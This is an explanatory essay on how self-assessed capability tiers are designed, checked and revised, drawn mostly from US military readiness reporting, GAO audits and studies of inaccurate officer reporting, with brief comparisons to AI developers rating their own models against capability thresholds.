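# Self-assessed capability tiers: how they are set, checked and revised

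## What a self-assessed capability tier is

A self-assessed capability tier is a grade on a short, ordered scale that an organisation gives to itself or to something it is responsible for. The grade indicates how able the organisation or thing is to do a stated job. In September 2005 General John Abizaid, the US commander for the Middle East, told senators that one Iraqi army battalion was in the top tier of the readiness scale for Iraqi units. A report from about three months earlier had put three in that tier. The transcript is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Military Operations and Stabilization Activities in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2008).

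A drop like that has at least four possible explanations. Two battalions may have become weaker. They may have been weak all along, and better evidence has now come in. A different, stricter officer may have done the rating. Or somebody may have changed the standard for the top tier. The numbers alone are consistent with all four, so anyone who wants to know whether the Iraqi army was improving has to find out which one applies.

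Armed forces grade their own units, health ministries grade their own preparedness for epidemics, and contractors and care homes grade their own practices. AI developers now do something similar when they state whether a new model has reached a level of dangerous capability.

### The basic terms

A *capability tier* means very little unless it is tied to a specific job. In the military, the tier usually concerns *readiness*, which the US Department of Defense defines as "the ability of military forces to fight and meet the demands of assigned missions". Herrera (2020) points out in *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness*, a guide for members of Congress, that this definition commits the armed forces to measuring their own ability. Herrera also distinguishes the missions a unit was designed for from those a superior has since assigned to it. An artillery battalion might be very well prepared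 to fire its guns but very poorly prepared to run a prison.

A *self-assessment* is a rating that comes from the rated body, its own commander, or an organisation answerable for its success. The last category matters for the Iraqi battalions, which were rated by US officers, according to CBS News' *Iraqi Military Not Ready For Solo*. Those officers were outside the Iraqi army, but their ratings can hardly be called independent, because they belonged to a coalition that was training that army and hoped to go home once it could fight.

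An *independent check* is a rating, inspection or audit by people who neither answer to the rated body nor gain from its tier. A consultant who reports to nobody in the organisation is still not independent if giving it a bad grade could lose them the next contract.

*Validity* is the degree to which a tier reflects the capability it names. *Reliability* is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater twice, give the same tier. A measure can easily have one without the other. Two clerks who count the flyable aircraft in a squadron will probably agree, so the count is reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of whether the squadron can fight. Herrera describes a squadron that reports 90 per cent of its aircraft as mission capable while it lacks the pilots or mechanics to carry out its mission. Herrera also quotes a 2019 interview in which General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's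 chief of staff, said the quickest way for him to raise the rate would be to stop flying. That would keep the aircraft in good condition but leave the crews out of practice.

Judgements of training are closer to what a war will demand, but they depend more on the commander's opinion, so two commanders may well grade the same unit differently. Some qualities are even harder to grade. Oliverio (2026), in *The US military measures readiness. What about adaptability?*, writes that the Pentagon can count deployable troops, but defence experts still don't know how to quantify judgement, initiative or the ability to adapt. A scale that omits these qualities will be easier to apply consistently, but whether it still measures the ability to fight depends on how much they matter.

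*Over-rating* means reporting more capability than the rated body has, and *under-rating* means reporting less. Either can be deliberate or an honest mistake, such as misreading a maintenance log. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study of dishonesty in the US Army, quotes a captain who for months reported 90 per cent of his vehicles as ready while believing that they would all break if he were ordered to move them.

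A *revision* is any later change to a reported tier, whether it results from a change in the unit's capability, the evidence, the rater or the definition. A tier can therefore be revised when the capability hasn't changed, although people tend to assume it has.

### Ordered grades and unequal steps

Tiers are ordered, but one can safely assume little else about them. The C-levels, the US scale for overall unit readiness, show why. In the official definitions, which Herrera reproduces, a C-1 unit has the resources and training for the full wartime missions it exists to perform. A C-2 unit can undertake most of those missions, and a C-3 unit can undertake many, but not all, portions of them. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training to undertake them, although a superior may still send it to carry out portions of them with what it has.

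The grades form what statisticians call an ordinal scale. Their order is clear, but the distances between them are not, because words such as "full", "most" and "many" don't fix how much ability separates one grade from the next. A unit that moves from C-1 to C-2 loses some flexibility. One that moves from C-3 to C-4 needs more resources or training to undertake its wartime missions, and may be sent to do only portions of those missions until it gets them. The second drop looks bigger, but the definitions give no way to measure it.

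Averages of tiers are therefore misleading. If half the units in one army are at C-1 and half at C-3, and every unit in another army is at C-2, the two armies have the same average, but a planner would not treat them as interchangeable. Counting the units in every tier avoids this problem. At the 2005 hearing, for example, Senator Carl Levin asked for the numbers at the second and third levels as well.

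Organisations do arithmetic on ordered grades anyway. In one part of the American system, a commander marks each essential task as trained, needs practice or untrained. The method scores these marks 3, 2 and 1 and turns the total into a percentage of the best possible score:

training score = 100 × (3 × trained + 2 × needs practice + 1 × untrained) ÷ (3 × number of tasks)

Two units with five tasks each can get the same score from different ratings. If one is trained in two tasks, needs practice in two and is untrained in one, it scores 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 points out of 15, or 73.3 per cent. If the other is trained in one task and needs practice in four, it also scores 11 points (3 + 8). The scores match because the formula gives the step from untrained to needing practice the same value as the step from needing practice to trained.

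But the final ratings differ. Under the rules Herrera sets out, a unit scoring 73.3 per cent gets the second training level, T-2, unless it has an untrained task, which lowers it to T-3. This suggests that whoever wrote the rules did not trust the equal steps either, and added an exception where they would do the most harm.

Even a numbered label may not be a grade. C-5, for example, marks a unit that is undergoing a change ordered by its superiors, such as an overhaul of its resources, and is temporarily unprepared for its wartime missions. Such a unit might be capable of other work, so C-5 does not simply mean one level worse than C-4.

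### Three uses of a tier

People usually assign a tier so that someone can use it, and how it will be used affects which tier the rater would prefer.

Tiers help to allocate resources. Herrera writes that Congress frequently treats reported readiness levels as a key input when it decides how much money defence needs. A commander who is short of mechanics therefore has a reason to rate low, since a visible shortage is the best argument for more mechanics. Where funding depends on success, the incentive is to rate high. The head of a training programme who reports that the trainees are no better than last year may lose the programme's funding. These motives are weak evidence of what any particular commander did.

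Outside authorities also use tiers to judge how well the rated body and its leaders are doing. Leaders may inflate ratings because few people enjoy telling a superior or a legislature that they have fallen short, but a low rating at the start of their tenure makes their later progress look larger. Wong and Gerras, both professors at the US Army War College, heard repeatedly from officers about how American units rated the foreign forces they were partnering. One colonel said that ratings dropped when he arrived, for instance from green to red, and climbed back to green as he prepared to leave.

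Part of the pattern could be innocent, since a newcomer may judge more strictly and a force that has had a year of help should improve. But real improvement would not vanish each time a new American unit took over, so the repeated drop is hard to explain by capability alone. Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of officers and did not count how many ratings moved this way, but their evidence still shows that one commander can have reasons to shade a rating down and then up within a single tour.

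The remaining use is to trigger an action that someone has promised, or a law requires, once a tier is reached. The temptation to misstate a result is then strongest near the cut-off, the measured value where one tier ends and the next begins, because a small misstatement there can change the tier. Whether a body is tempted to rate itself too high or too low depends on who bears the consequences. An AI developer that has promised stronger safeguards above a capability threshold faces expense and delay if it finds that its model has crossed the threshold, which is a reason to under-rate the model. The same developer might over-rate it because a fearsome model impresses customers, or because it would rather take precautions than answer for a disaster.

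A military command has a reason to over-rate its partner forces if its own troops can leave once those partners reach the top tier. It can reduce this incentive by refusing to tie withdrawals to the ratings. General George Casey, who commanded the coalition in Iraq, told Levin that no number of Iraqi battalions at a given level would automatically release American ones. But without that link, outsiders have no standard to hold the command to. Senator John McCain complained at the same hearing that the generals were planning withdrawals without meeting any criteria he could see.

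One tier can have several uses at once. In *Stabilizing Iraq*, testimony from 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, argued that Congress needed the detailed ratings of Iraqi units both to decide on appropriations and to exercise oversight. A commander who wants money and a good reputation from the same rating is under pressure to rate the unit both higher and lower, and an outsider can't tell from the incentives alone which pressure had more effect.

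The use of a tier also determines which mistake is worse. Over-rating a battalion can send soldiers into a fight they are not equipped to win, so rating low when in doubt is the cautious choice for a commander. Under-rating is worse when the tier is a threshold for dangerous AI capability. Rating low when in doubt is then reckless, because the developer may release a hazardous model behind weak safeguards.

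### Who takes part

Any system of self-assessed tiers has a *rater*, who assigns the tier, a *checker*, who tests whether it is right, and a *user*, who acts on it. In the US military, the rater is normally the unit commander, who follows their service's regulations but has some freedom to depart from the calculated result.

The rating then goes to higher headquarters, which uses it and often edits it somewhat. Herrera recounts that the armed services kept their own versions of the Defense Readiness Reporting System so that they could correct errors and problems of interpretation before the data reached the central one. That aim is reasonable, but it means that a rating may change after the person who saw the unit submits it and before others read it.

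Inspectors do some of the checking. In 2012, for example, the Army's inspector general examined whether companies preparing for deployment could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks, and found that they could not do so at any of the 16 locations inspected. Wong and Gerras argue from this finding that some of the reports to the contrary must have been inaccurate. An inspector general answers to the Army but not to the company commander, so this check is independent of the unit but not of the institution.

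Congress, which is further removed from the units, pays for the forces and can demand information about them. By law, the Secretary of Defense must give it a summary of each case in which a commander raised or lowered a unit's combat readiness rating, with the commander's reasons. GAO does the checking for Congress. Because it is outside the Pentagon, it is the most independent of these bodies and also the most dependent on others for data. GAO's *Stabilizing Iraq* (2006) argued that reports on individual Iraqi units gave more insight than totals of overall ratings. At the time of the 2007 testimony, GAO had been asking for the unit reports for many months and was still waiting. Without such reports, an auditor can criticise the totals but can't say whether any one battalion belongs in its tier.

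Users sometimes discount ratings they doubt. Army staff officers in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they knew much of the data from units was wrong, and one added that senior leaders treated it with scepticism. But discounting every rating also penalises honest commanders. If everyone reads "90 per cent" as "perhaps 70", a commander who truthfully reports 70 looks like a failure.

AI developers have people in most of the same roles, though the fit is loose.

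| Role | US military unit | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Unit commander | Staff who test the model |
| Decision above the rater | Higher headquarters | Executives who decide whether the model counts as past a threshold |
| Checker inside the institution | Inspectors general | Internal reviewers outside the testing team |
| Checker outside it | GAO | Outside evaluators, including government institutes |
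| User | Commanders, planners and Congress | The developer itself, governments, customers and the public |

The largest difference is who writes the scale. A battalion commander can skew a rating but cannot redefine C-1, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, several levels up, set the definitions. An AI developer has typically written its own thresholds, run its own tests against them and decided what the results mean. It also bears the consequences if it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold.

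## Writing the scale

The writer of a capability scale must decide what the grades mean, what to measure, where one grade ends and the next begins, and how to combine several measurements into a single grade. The American system is a useful example because much of it is public. Each service writes its own rules for applying the Joint Chiefs' C-levels. Many of the numbers appear in *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010), a U.S. Army regulation for its commanders. The definitions and cut-offs given here are from that edition, though the Army published a newer one in 2022.

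### The official grades

The definitions of C-1 to C-4 cover how much of its wartime work a unit can do, how freely it could choose among ways of doing it, how exposed its people and equipment would be, and how much compensation it would need for its deficiencies.

| Level | Wartime functions the unit can perform | Freedom to choose how | Added vulnerability | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
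| C-1 | All | Not limited | None | None |
| C-2 | Most | Isolated decreases | None in most expected situations | Little, if any |
| C-3 | Many, but not all | Significant decreases | Some in many, but not all, expected situations | Significant |
| C-4 | Needs more resources or training, though superiors may still send it to do portions of a mission | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

A superior who sends a C-3 unit to war should therefore expect its soldiers to face more danger in many situations. That is useful to know, but the added wording is no more exact than "most" or "many". Two competent officers could easily disagree about whether a loss of flexibility is "isolated" or "significant".

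The U.S. Army deals with this by having each unit first calculate a level for each of four areas. The commander then compares the result with the definitions to set the C-level. The Army calls the calculation a "measurement" because it is largely objective, and the C-level an "assessment" because the comparison is largely a matter of judgement.

### What the Army counts

The four measured areas are personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition and training.

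A unit calculates three personnel figures. The first is the number of available soldiers divided by the number required. The second is the same ratio, but counts only available soldiers who are qualified for the jobs they hold. The third is the average level of five groups of senior ranks, from junior sergeants up to colonels. The worst of the three sets the personnel level.

For equipment on hand, the unit compares what it has with what it needs, one type of item at a time. It makes a separate calculation for its "pacing items", the major weapons, aircraft and other equipment central to its job, and the lower result counts. The next area, equipment condition, depends on the percentage of this equipment that is fully mission capable. A broken lorry therefore counts in full as equipment on hand but lowers the percentage for condition, so a headquarters can tell whether the unit needs more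 lorries or mechanics to repair the ones it has.

Training depends on how well the unit has mastered its essential tasks, under the scoring formula already described.

These are some of the cut-offs, in percentages of what the unit requires:

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available soldiers | 90–100 | 80–89 | 70–79 | 69 or less |
| Available soldiers qualified for their jobs | 85–100 | 75–84 | 65–74 | 64 or less |
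| Aircraft on hand | 90–100 | 80–89 | 65–79 | Below 65 |
| Other equipment on hand | 90–100 | 80–89 | 60–79 | Below 60 |

The equipment rows apply to types of item that come in quantities of 21 or more. The printed regulation gives level 2 for equipment as "89–90 percent", which must be a misprint for 89–80. The whole-number bands also leave a gap between 89 and 90, so a scale like this needs a rule for rounding values such as 89.6.

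Cut-offs for different measures determine which shortages count as equally serious. The Army puts a unit with 79 per cent of its soldiers at level 3 for strength, and a unit with qualified soldiers in 74 per cent of its jobs at level 3 for qualification. It may be right to treat those shortages as equally serious, but that is a judgement about fighting, and counting soldiers more carefully won't settle it.

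The definition of "available" also matters a lot. Normally a soldier must be fit to deploy and either present or able to arrive within 72 hours. But soldiers who haven't completed their required medical examinations also count, unless a doctor or dentist has examined them and advised in writing against deploying them. The commander still may not deploy them until the examinations are done, so a unit can reach 90 per cent partly by counting people it isn't yet allowed to send.

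The scale leaves out more than judgement and initiative. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003), the Pentagon was omitting eight legally required indicators from its reports to Congress. Among them were personnel morale, for which it said it had no data source, and the condition of equipment outside the main reporting system, for which it said there was no reasonable measurement. Both reasons are understandable, but the omissions mean that a unit with miserable soldiers and failing secondary equipment could get the same ratings as one without those problems.

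### The lowest-area rule

A unit's overall level is the worst of its levels across all areas. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2021) describes the same rule for all the services. Army commanders may not change the level of a measured area, but they may report a higher or lower overall level than the rule gives.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a scale has cut-offs at 90, 80 and 70, so that 90 or more is tier 1, 80 to 89 is tier 2, 70 to 79 is tier 3 and anything lower is tier 4. A unit's results are:

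| Area | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 94 | 1 |
| Equipment on hand | 91 | 1 |
| Equipment condition | 88 | 2 |
| Training | 79 | 3 |

The lowest-area rule puts this unit in tier 3 because its lowest score is 79. Averaging the scores instead gives (94 + 91 + 88 + 79) ÷ 4 = 88, which is tier 2. If training raised the lowest score by one point, to 80, the lowest-area rule would also put the unit in tier 2.

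The case for using the lowest area is that military resources mostly can't substitute for each other. A tank battalion might score 100 each for personnel, equipment on hand and equipment condition, but 20 for training. Its average of 80 would put it in tier 2 on an averaging scale, even though its crews can barely use their tanks. The lowest-area rule puts it in tier 4, which seems clearly right, and also shows a superior where to look for the problem.

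The drawback is that the rule ignores all but the worst result. A unit that scores 70 in all four areas gets the same tier 3 as the unit in the table, even though the unit in the table scores higher in every area. A commander with one persistently weak area cannot raise the overall tier by improving the others.

The rule also gets harsher as the designer adds areas. Suppose a unit has an 80 per cent chance of reaching tier 2 or better in any given area, and that the areas are independent. With four areas, its chance of reaching tier 2 or better overall is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With eight, it is about 17 per cent. Real areas aren't independent, since a unit short of mechanics will probably have broken vehicles too, so the effect is probably smaller. But a ministry that adds four new areas to its scale may still see its units' overall tiers fall when the units themselves haven't got worse.

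A scale also needs a rule for blank results. A US Army unit reports level 6 for an area it can't measure, for example when a civilian contractor maintains its equipment and the unit can't determine the equipment's condition. The unit leaves the 6 out when it works out its lowest area, although its commander is supposed to consider it. But when a larger formation combines its subordinate units' reports, it counts a 6 as a 4, the worst level. Leaving blanks out gives units a reason not to measure their weak areas, while counting them as failures is unfair to a unit with nothing to measure, such as an office with no equipment requirements.

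### What wide bands hide

In the invented example, one extra point in training changed the unit's tier. But training could have fallen from 79 to 70, or personnel from 94 to 70, and the overall tier would still have been 3. Somebody who saw only the tier would notice a trivial improvement but miss a serious decline.

In 2003, GAO criticised the Pentagon's rules for sorting personnel levels into bands at least 10 percentage points wide and for not requiring anyone to report the actual percentage outside the department. The top rating covered everything from 90 to 100 per cent. GAO had raised the same problem in 1998. The Pentagon office responsible for readiness reporting acknowledged that the measurements were imprecise and pointed to a new system it was developing.

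Bands are useful because a general following hundreds of units can't react to every percentage point, and a drop from 93 to 92 per cent may only mean that two soldiers have the flu. But a report can keep the bands and still meet GAO's objection by giving both the tier and the number behind it. Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the numbers, since they would interest an enemy. That justifies withholding them from the public, but not from Congress, which receives classified readiness reports.

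### Resources or demonstrated performance

All of this measures what a unit has and how it has trained, but doesn't directly measure whether the unit can do its job. The Pentagon therefore added a measure in which a commander now answers "yes", "qualified yes" or "no" to whether the unit can do each essential task.

In the U.S. Army's official definitions, "yes" means that the unit can do the task to standard under the specified conditions. Whenever possible, that answer should rest on performance in training or operations. "Qualified yes" means that the commander expects the unit to meet that standard, but nobody has yet seen it do so. "No" means that the unit can't currently do the task to standard. A unit may answer "yes" or "qualified yes" only if it has the resources for the task, or its superiors have explicitly set them aside, so that it could start within 72 hours or its alert time,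 whichever is shorter.

The answers then combine into one for the whole unit. A single "no" makes the overall answer "no". Otherwise the majority decides, and the commander picks if there is a tie. A unit with three tasks at "yes" and two at "qualified yes" reports "yes", whereas a lowest-area rule would have made it "qualified yes". The designers were stricter about tasks that a unit can't do than about tasks that it hasn't yet shown it can do.

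The middle grade is somewhat ambiguous. For a single task it reflects a lack of evidence, but for a whole unit it reflects ability. GAO describes such a unit as able to do all or most tasks to standard under most conditions. A planner should treat these cases differently, because a unit that nobody has tested needs an exercise, while one that can't operate in some conditions needs help or a different assignment.

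The two measures can also move in different directions. GAO compared them for fiscal years 2017 to 2019, using groups of similar units that it called mission areas, such as fighters, destroyers and ground combat forces. For each group, it calculated how often units had reported each level. The public version of the report shows that readiness rose on land, fell at sea and had mixed results in the air, space and cyberspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that resource ratings rose in 10 of the 19 mission areas, while mission ratings rose in only 5. At least five mission areas must therefore have improved in resources but not in mission rating.

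(The magazine placed all five of the mission-rating improvements in the land domain. GAO lists only three ground mission areas, so that can't be right, and at least two of the five must have been elsewhere.)

One possible reason that resources improved more widely than the ability to do the job is delay, because a squadron that receives new mechanics this year may not fly better until next year. Commanders may also have been judging their units against a harder task, since the 2018 defence strategy refocused the armed forces on conflict with powers such as China and Russia. A third possible reason is that three of the four services had set goals for their C-levels, ranging from 66 to 80 per cent of units at C-1 or C-2, while officials told GAO that the services had no goals for mission ratings. Organisations tend to improve the number they have a target for, and they sometimes do so without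 improving what it measures.

The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. GAO left out the detailed ratings because the Pentagon had classified them, and it warned that the units it selected do not represent the whole force. But the comparison does show that someone who saw only the resource ratings would have had a more favorable impression.

An auditor can check resource measures against personnel and supply records, and a budget official can use them to see what to buy. But they miss what the records don't cover. GAO noted in 2003 that the unit ratings didn't reflect restrictions on the use of training ranges, or whether a unit's chemical and biological protection equipment was usable. Performance measures come closer to showing whether a unit can do its mission, but they need realistic exercises, which are expensive, and someone to judge them. The mission-task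 ratings have no formula or weights, so they depend entirely on the commander's judgement.

If an organisation can maintain both a rating of its resources and an overall judgement of whether it can do its job, it should probably keep both and pay attention when they differ. In U.S. Army reports, a commander who reports C-4 but answers "yes" overall must explain why the shortages don't stop the unit from doing its job.

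### A fixed standard or the mission at hand

The C-level rates a unit against the wartime work it exists to do. That standard stays the same whatever the unit is currently doing, so a headquarters can compare ratings from one year to the next, as long as the definition of the top tier hasn't changed. The headquarters can also see what it loses by using units for other work, because a drop in their C-levels should mean that their wartime skills have declined.

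But an officer can't tell from the C-level which unit to choose for that other work. In 1998 combat units reported only on their wartime missions, but GAO found that by September 2002 they were also reporting on their assigned missions. The Army does this with the A-level, which uses the same four grades but measures a unit's people and equipment against the mission it has been assigned. When that mission covers everything the unit exists to do, the A-level and the C-level are the same.

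An assigned-mission rating is more useful for deciding which units to send but less useful for tracking a force over time, because superiors can raise it by assigning easier missions. A unit can go from A-3 to A-1 the day it moves from a hard mission to an easy one. The A-level measures only manning and equipping, whereas the C-level also measures equipment condition and training. A unit with several assigned missions gets an A-level only for the main one and can give only the yes-or-no ratings for the rest.

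An organisation that publishes a single tier has to choose between these standards and should say which one it used. A rating of "ready" means little if half the units rated themselves for a full-scale war and the other half for a humanitarian mission.

### Counting help from outside

Few units go to war with only what they own. They borrow people, pick up vehicles kept for them abroad, and rely on others for fuel and repairs. Ignoring this support in a scale will under-rate units that would do well with it, but counting it too generously will over-rate units that would be helpless if it failed to arrive.

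The U.S. Army takes a middle position. A unit may count equipment that it possesses, controls or could have within 72 hours, even if the equipment isn't on its own books. It may also count vehicles already in the theatre of war if there is an established plan to hand them over and the responsible headquarters has directed the unit to include them. A commander may count a substitute for a missing item if the substitute can do the same work and a colonel or equivalent approves the swap.

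Two units may both count the same shared resource. The Army tries to prevent this by counting resources for the unit that controls them rather than the unit that owns them. When a soldier goes temporarily to another unit under formal orders, the home unit still lists the soldier as assigned but not as available, and the receiving unit counts the soldier as available. Borrowed equipment generally counts for the unit that holds it. These rules handle individual loans, but they don't cover a helicopter company that six battalions all expect to use in the same week, because each battalion's plans can be reasonable when considered separately.

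They also don't show how much of a tier depends on borrowed resources. Congress wanted figures on borrowed manpower, but these were among the indicators missing in 2003. The Pentagon replied that it had such data for only a limited part of the deployable force and that the data might not mean much without a better way to collect them. A simple alternative is to publish two tiers, one with the expected support and one without it. The gap between them would show how dependent the unit is on that support, but commanders would have to produce a second rating every month.

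### A milestone or a level to maintain

The scales described so far record capability at one point in time, so their results go out of date. Some organisations instead use a milestone, where a team that passes a test counts as capable from then on. The Cyber Mission Force, a set of teams that attack and defend computer networks for the US military, clearly illustrates the problem with milestones.

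Cyber Command and the services began building the first 133 teams in 2013. In May 2018 the command announced that all of them had achieved "full operational capability", which officials said meant that a team had been evaluated as able to perform its mission as designed. But according to GAO's *DOD Training* (2019), as of November 2018 many of the teams no longer had a full staff of trained people and so did not meet the command's own readiness standards. GAO removed the teams' readiness levels from the public version of the report, so the public cannot tell how many teams fell short.

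Some of this had ordinary causes. Officials told GAO that security clearances took a long time and that operations left the teams little time for training. The services had also moved people from one team to another, which weakened the teams those people left.

Moving people between teams is a particular problem for a milestone. Suppose one team passes its evaluation in March, then gives its ten best people to another team, which passes in June. The command can truthfully report that two teams have passed the milestone, even if it couldn't field both at full strength in July. GAO made the general point that readiness requires teams to have enough trained people at the same time, which a count of teams that have each passed at some point can't show. The Army's regulation tells commanders not to shift soldiers between units just to improve their reports, which suggests that the temptation is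 old.

The deadline made matters worse. The command's senior leaders wanted every team to pass the milestone by 1 October 2018, and a planning document from the time ranked this above operational readiness. The command met the deadline with months to spare. Its announcement that 133 teams were fully operational was accurate in the sense that they had passed the evaluation it referred to, but a member of Congress could easily have assumed that the teams were ready to operate.

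Milestones suit an organisation that is building something new. A deadline helps get courses running and posts filled, and a force with no teams has no level to maintain. Once the teams exist, a planner needs to know what they can do this month, and the original test becomes a less useful guide to that over time.

One remedy is to make the milestone expire. Cyber Command required every team to recertify at least every two years, and after replacing half or more of its members. Under rules Cyber Command issued in December 2017, a team needed an evaluated exercise or operation within the past 12 months to get the best training rating. These rules help, but a team could still lose just under half its members and keep its certification for the rest of the two years.

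Recertification also depends on a consistent test. The command supplied a joint team of assessors for about half of the certifications. In the others, the services judged their own teams, sometimes with assessors from the same chain of command. Service officials told GAO that the manual gave assessors checklists but no clear guidance on how to decide whether a team had met the standard for a task. Two teams with quite different abilities could therefore both pass.

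A new Army unit reports C-5 while it is forming, until it reaches at least level 3 in all four areas or its time runs out. Once it has reported C-3, it moves to the ordinary monthly scale and can't go back to C-5. If it then gets worse, it has to report C-4 like any other unit.

Cyber Command moved in this direction too, with new reporting rules that put readiness ahead of milestones. It also gave each member of the force a unique identifier so that it could see when people changed teams. GAO made no recommendation on this problem, because the changes were recent and the quarterly reports already showed some improvement. A later GAO report, however, found that the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps still tracked their cyber staff by career field, while Cyber Command filled its teams by work role, so service officials could not tell whether particular roles on the teams were short of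 people.

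## Rating a unit from inside

In the US Army, commanders rate their own units. Much of the rating comes from databases, but the commander's opinion enters at several points, some of which are easier for outsiders to see than others.

### How a commander produces a rating

The steps here follow the 2010 edition of the Army's regulation, so details such as who must approve an upgrade may have changed since.

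An active unit reports every month on its condition as of the 15th. Its staff download records from the Army's personnel, medical, supply and property systems, and the commander checks them against what the unit really has. If the personnel system still lists a sergeant who left last week, the commander should report the correct number. The commander must also ask the people who run the system to fix the record, or the same error will probably come back next month. Corrections like this make reports more accurate, but they also let commanders change the inputs to a calculation whose result they aren't allowed to change.

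The reporting software calculates levels for personnel, equipment on hand and equipment condition. No database records whether a company can attack at night, so for training the commander grades each essential task and the formula turns those grades into a level. The training level looks like the other three on the form, but it is calculated from the commander's opinions.

The worst of the four levels becomes the provisional C-level, which the commander may move up or down within limits that depend on rank:

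| Unit | Change its commander may make alone | Who must approve a two-level change |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion or smaller | One level | A colonel or civilian equivalent above the unit |
| Brigade | One level | A general or senior civilian above the unit |
| Division, corps or other general's command | Two levels | Nobody |

The lieutenant colonel in charge of a battalion can change its rating by one level, such as from C-3 to C-2, without asking anybody. A two-level change, such as C-4 to C-2, needs a colonel's agreement, and the commander must give reasons on the form. The colonel's review is some protection, although the colonel may also want the battalion to look good. Only Army headquarters can approve a three-level change, such as C-4 to C-1.

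Higher headquarters reviews the report but may not change the levels, except to correct computation errors or administrative defects. A superior who disagrees can add comments. The U.S. Army wants the report to reflect the commander's personal assessment, and holds the commander "solely responsible" for its accuracy. This rule prevents a general from quietly raising a low rating before passing the report up, though the general can still let subordinates know beforehand which ratings would be welcome.

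Units deployed abroad may send a shorter report, in which commanders normally judge the four measured levels themselves instead of calculating them. This saves work during a war, but it also means that the ratings of units in action may rely the least on measurement.

### What GAO found in the reports

In legislation for fiscal year 1999, Congress told the Pentagon to build a readiness reporting system that was objective, accurate and timely. The new system added the "yes", "qualified yes" and "no" ratings. When GAO reviewed it in 2009, the Pentagon had committed about $96.5 million to it. GAO concluded that its measures were less objective and less precise than those of the old system, and no more timely. This isn't very surprising, since the ratings depend on the commander's judgement. GAO also found that the developers had tested the software poorly, without well-defined plans.

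Two years later GAO examined how units filled in their reports. Its staff visited 33 Army and 20 Marine Corps units and searched both services' databases. They chose the units for variety, so the visits show what kinds of inconsistency existed but not how common each was. The database searches are better evidence of that.

Marine units had to report at least every 30 days. Between May 2010 and January 2011 they filed 2,838 reports, of which 1,395, or 49 per cent, were late. Most of the late reports, 784, missed the deadline by only one to four days. The 80 that were more than 30 days late are more worrying, but they made up less than 3 per cent of all reports.

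Army officials said that about 97 per cent of their units reported on the 15th, as the rules required, but some reports contained older information. At one unit, an official had prepared the 15 January report and briefed the commander on it by 14 December, because the headquarters above needed the figures early for its own report. Other units stopped collecting data a few days before the deadline. If a unit stopped on the 12th and a soldier became unfit to deploy on the 13th, the change did not appear until the next month's report.

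Some Army units reported the number of people they actually had, while others copied the number from an official manning document even when the two differed. Some Marine units had changed equipment figures that the software filled in automatically, although only certain logistics units were allowed to change them.

"Qualified yes" had more than one meaning too. Marine headquarters officials thought it meant that a unit had trained for a mission but was not yet certified. Some Marine units used it when they had not trained for the mission but expected to be able to carry it out. GAO estimated that 94 per cent of Marine commanders who gave this answer explained it in a comment, so a reader could usually work out what a commander meant from a single report, but not from a total of the answers.

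GAO then looked for ratings that were inconsistent with each other. In a typical month, about 15 per cent of Army units at C-4 also gave a "yes" that was hard to reconcile with that rating. Some of the reports GAO sampled lacked the explanation the Army requires in such cases. Between 24 and 33 per cent of Marine units broke the rule linking the two ratings.

The Marine figure probably overstates the problem. Under the Marine rule, a unit at C-3 had to answer "no", even though C-3 means it can do many parts of its mission. A commander who answered "qualified yes" broke the rule but may have described the unit quite well. Marine officials acknowledged that the scales didn't match perfectly, and thought that some commanders had misunderstood the rule.

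The existing checks caught few of these problems. Higher commands reviewed the reports, but officials in both services admitted the reviews were incomplete. The Army had a checklist for commanders, but it was optional, and some officials said nobody used it. The software displayed warnings about contradictory answers but still accepted the reports.

GAO recommended clearer guidance, more reviews or software that rejects reports that break the rules. The Pentagon disagreed and said its controls were adequate, but it also described improvements under way that GAO thought were like those it had recommended. Rejecting contradictory reports would make the data more consistent but might not make them more accurate, because a commander can get a rejected report accepted by changing whichever answer is more convenient.

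The Army's 2010 rules removed some real ratings from the system. Active units back from deployment had to report C-5 for 180 days, and reserve units for 365, whatever their condition. The Army wanted a simple way to mark units that were rebuilding. GAO objected that Congress and the Pentagon could no longer see which of these units could respond to an emergency. The Pentagon replied that they could still see this from the yes-or-no task ratings. GAO answered that those ratings were subjective and, as the C-4 units showed, not always reliable, and that nobody could check them without a real C-level. GAO seems to have the better argument, since the Army could have marked these units with a separate label and kept the rating.

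Neither report shows how many units were over-rated. In 2009 GAO said it had not examined whether the ratings reflected what units could do, and in 2011 it checked units' reports against the reporting rules. A unit could be much weaker than its tier even if it followed every rule, or fight very well despite filing a late, contradictory report.

### What officers told Wong and Gerras

GAO could count inconsistencies but mostly couldn't tell why they occurred. Wong and Gerras asked officers about their reasons. They spoke with captains at Fort Benning and Fort Lee, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders at Carlisle Barracks. The discussions covered official reporting in general and mandatory training in particular.

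The discussions usually began with denials. Wong and Gerras write that after about 20 minutes, hints would emerge that something else was going on. Officers spoke of "fudging" or "checking the box", and then gave examples. One captain said the smartest member of a nine-man squad took an online course nine times, once in each man's name, so that everyone had a certificate.

Part of the explanation is that commanders were required to complete more training than they had time for. Wong's 2002 War College study found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training a year from company commanders, who had only 256 days available. A company that did nothing else would still have ended the year 41 days short. Every commander who reported full compliance under those conditions was either combining requirements in some way not counted in the study or reporting something untrue.

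Officers said that reporting the shortfall instead was rarely a real option, because the one commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent would look bad beside all those who reported 100. A commentary on the website War on the Rocks, which agreed with Wong and Gerras, warned that such honesty could destroy a career.

Wong and Gerras did not choose officers at random or count how many admitted to false reporting, so their claim that officers routinely lie can't be turned into a rate. They also pressed people who gave vague answers. At least some of the discussions took place in groups, since one officer refers to "anybody in this room", and people in a group can encourage one another to exaggerate or agree. But officers had little to gain by confessing, and people at very different ranks and posts described the same habits. The study is good evidence that false reporting happened and that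 many officers knew about it, but poor evidence of how often it happened.

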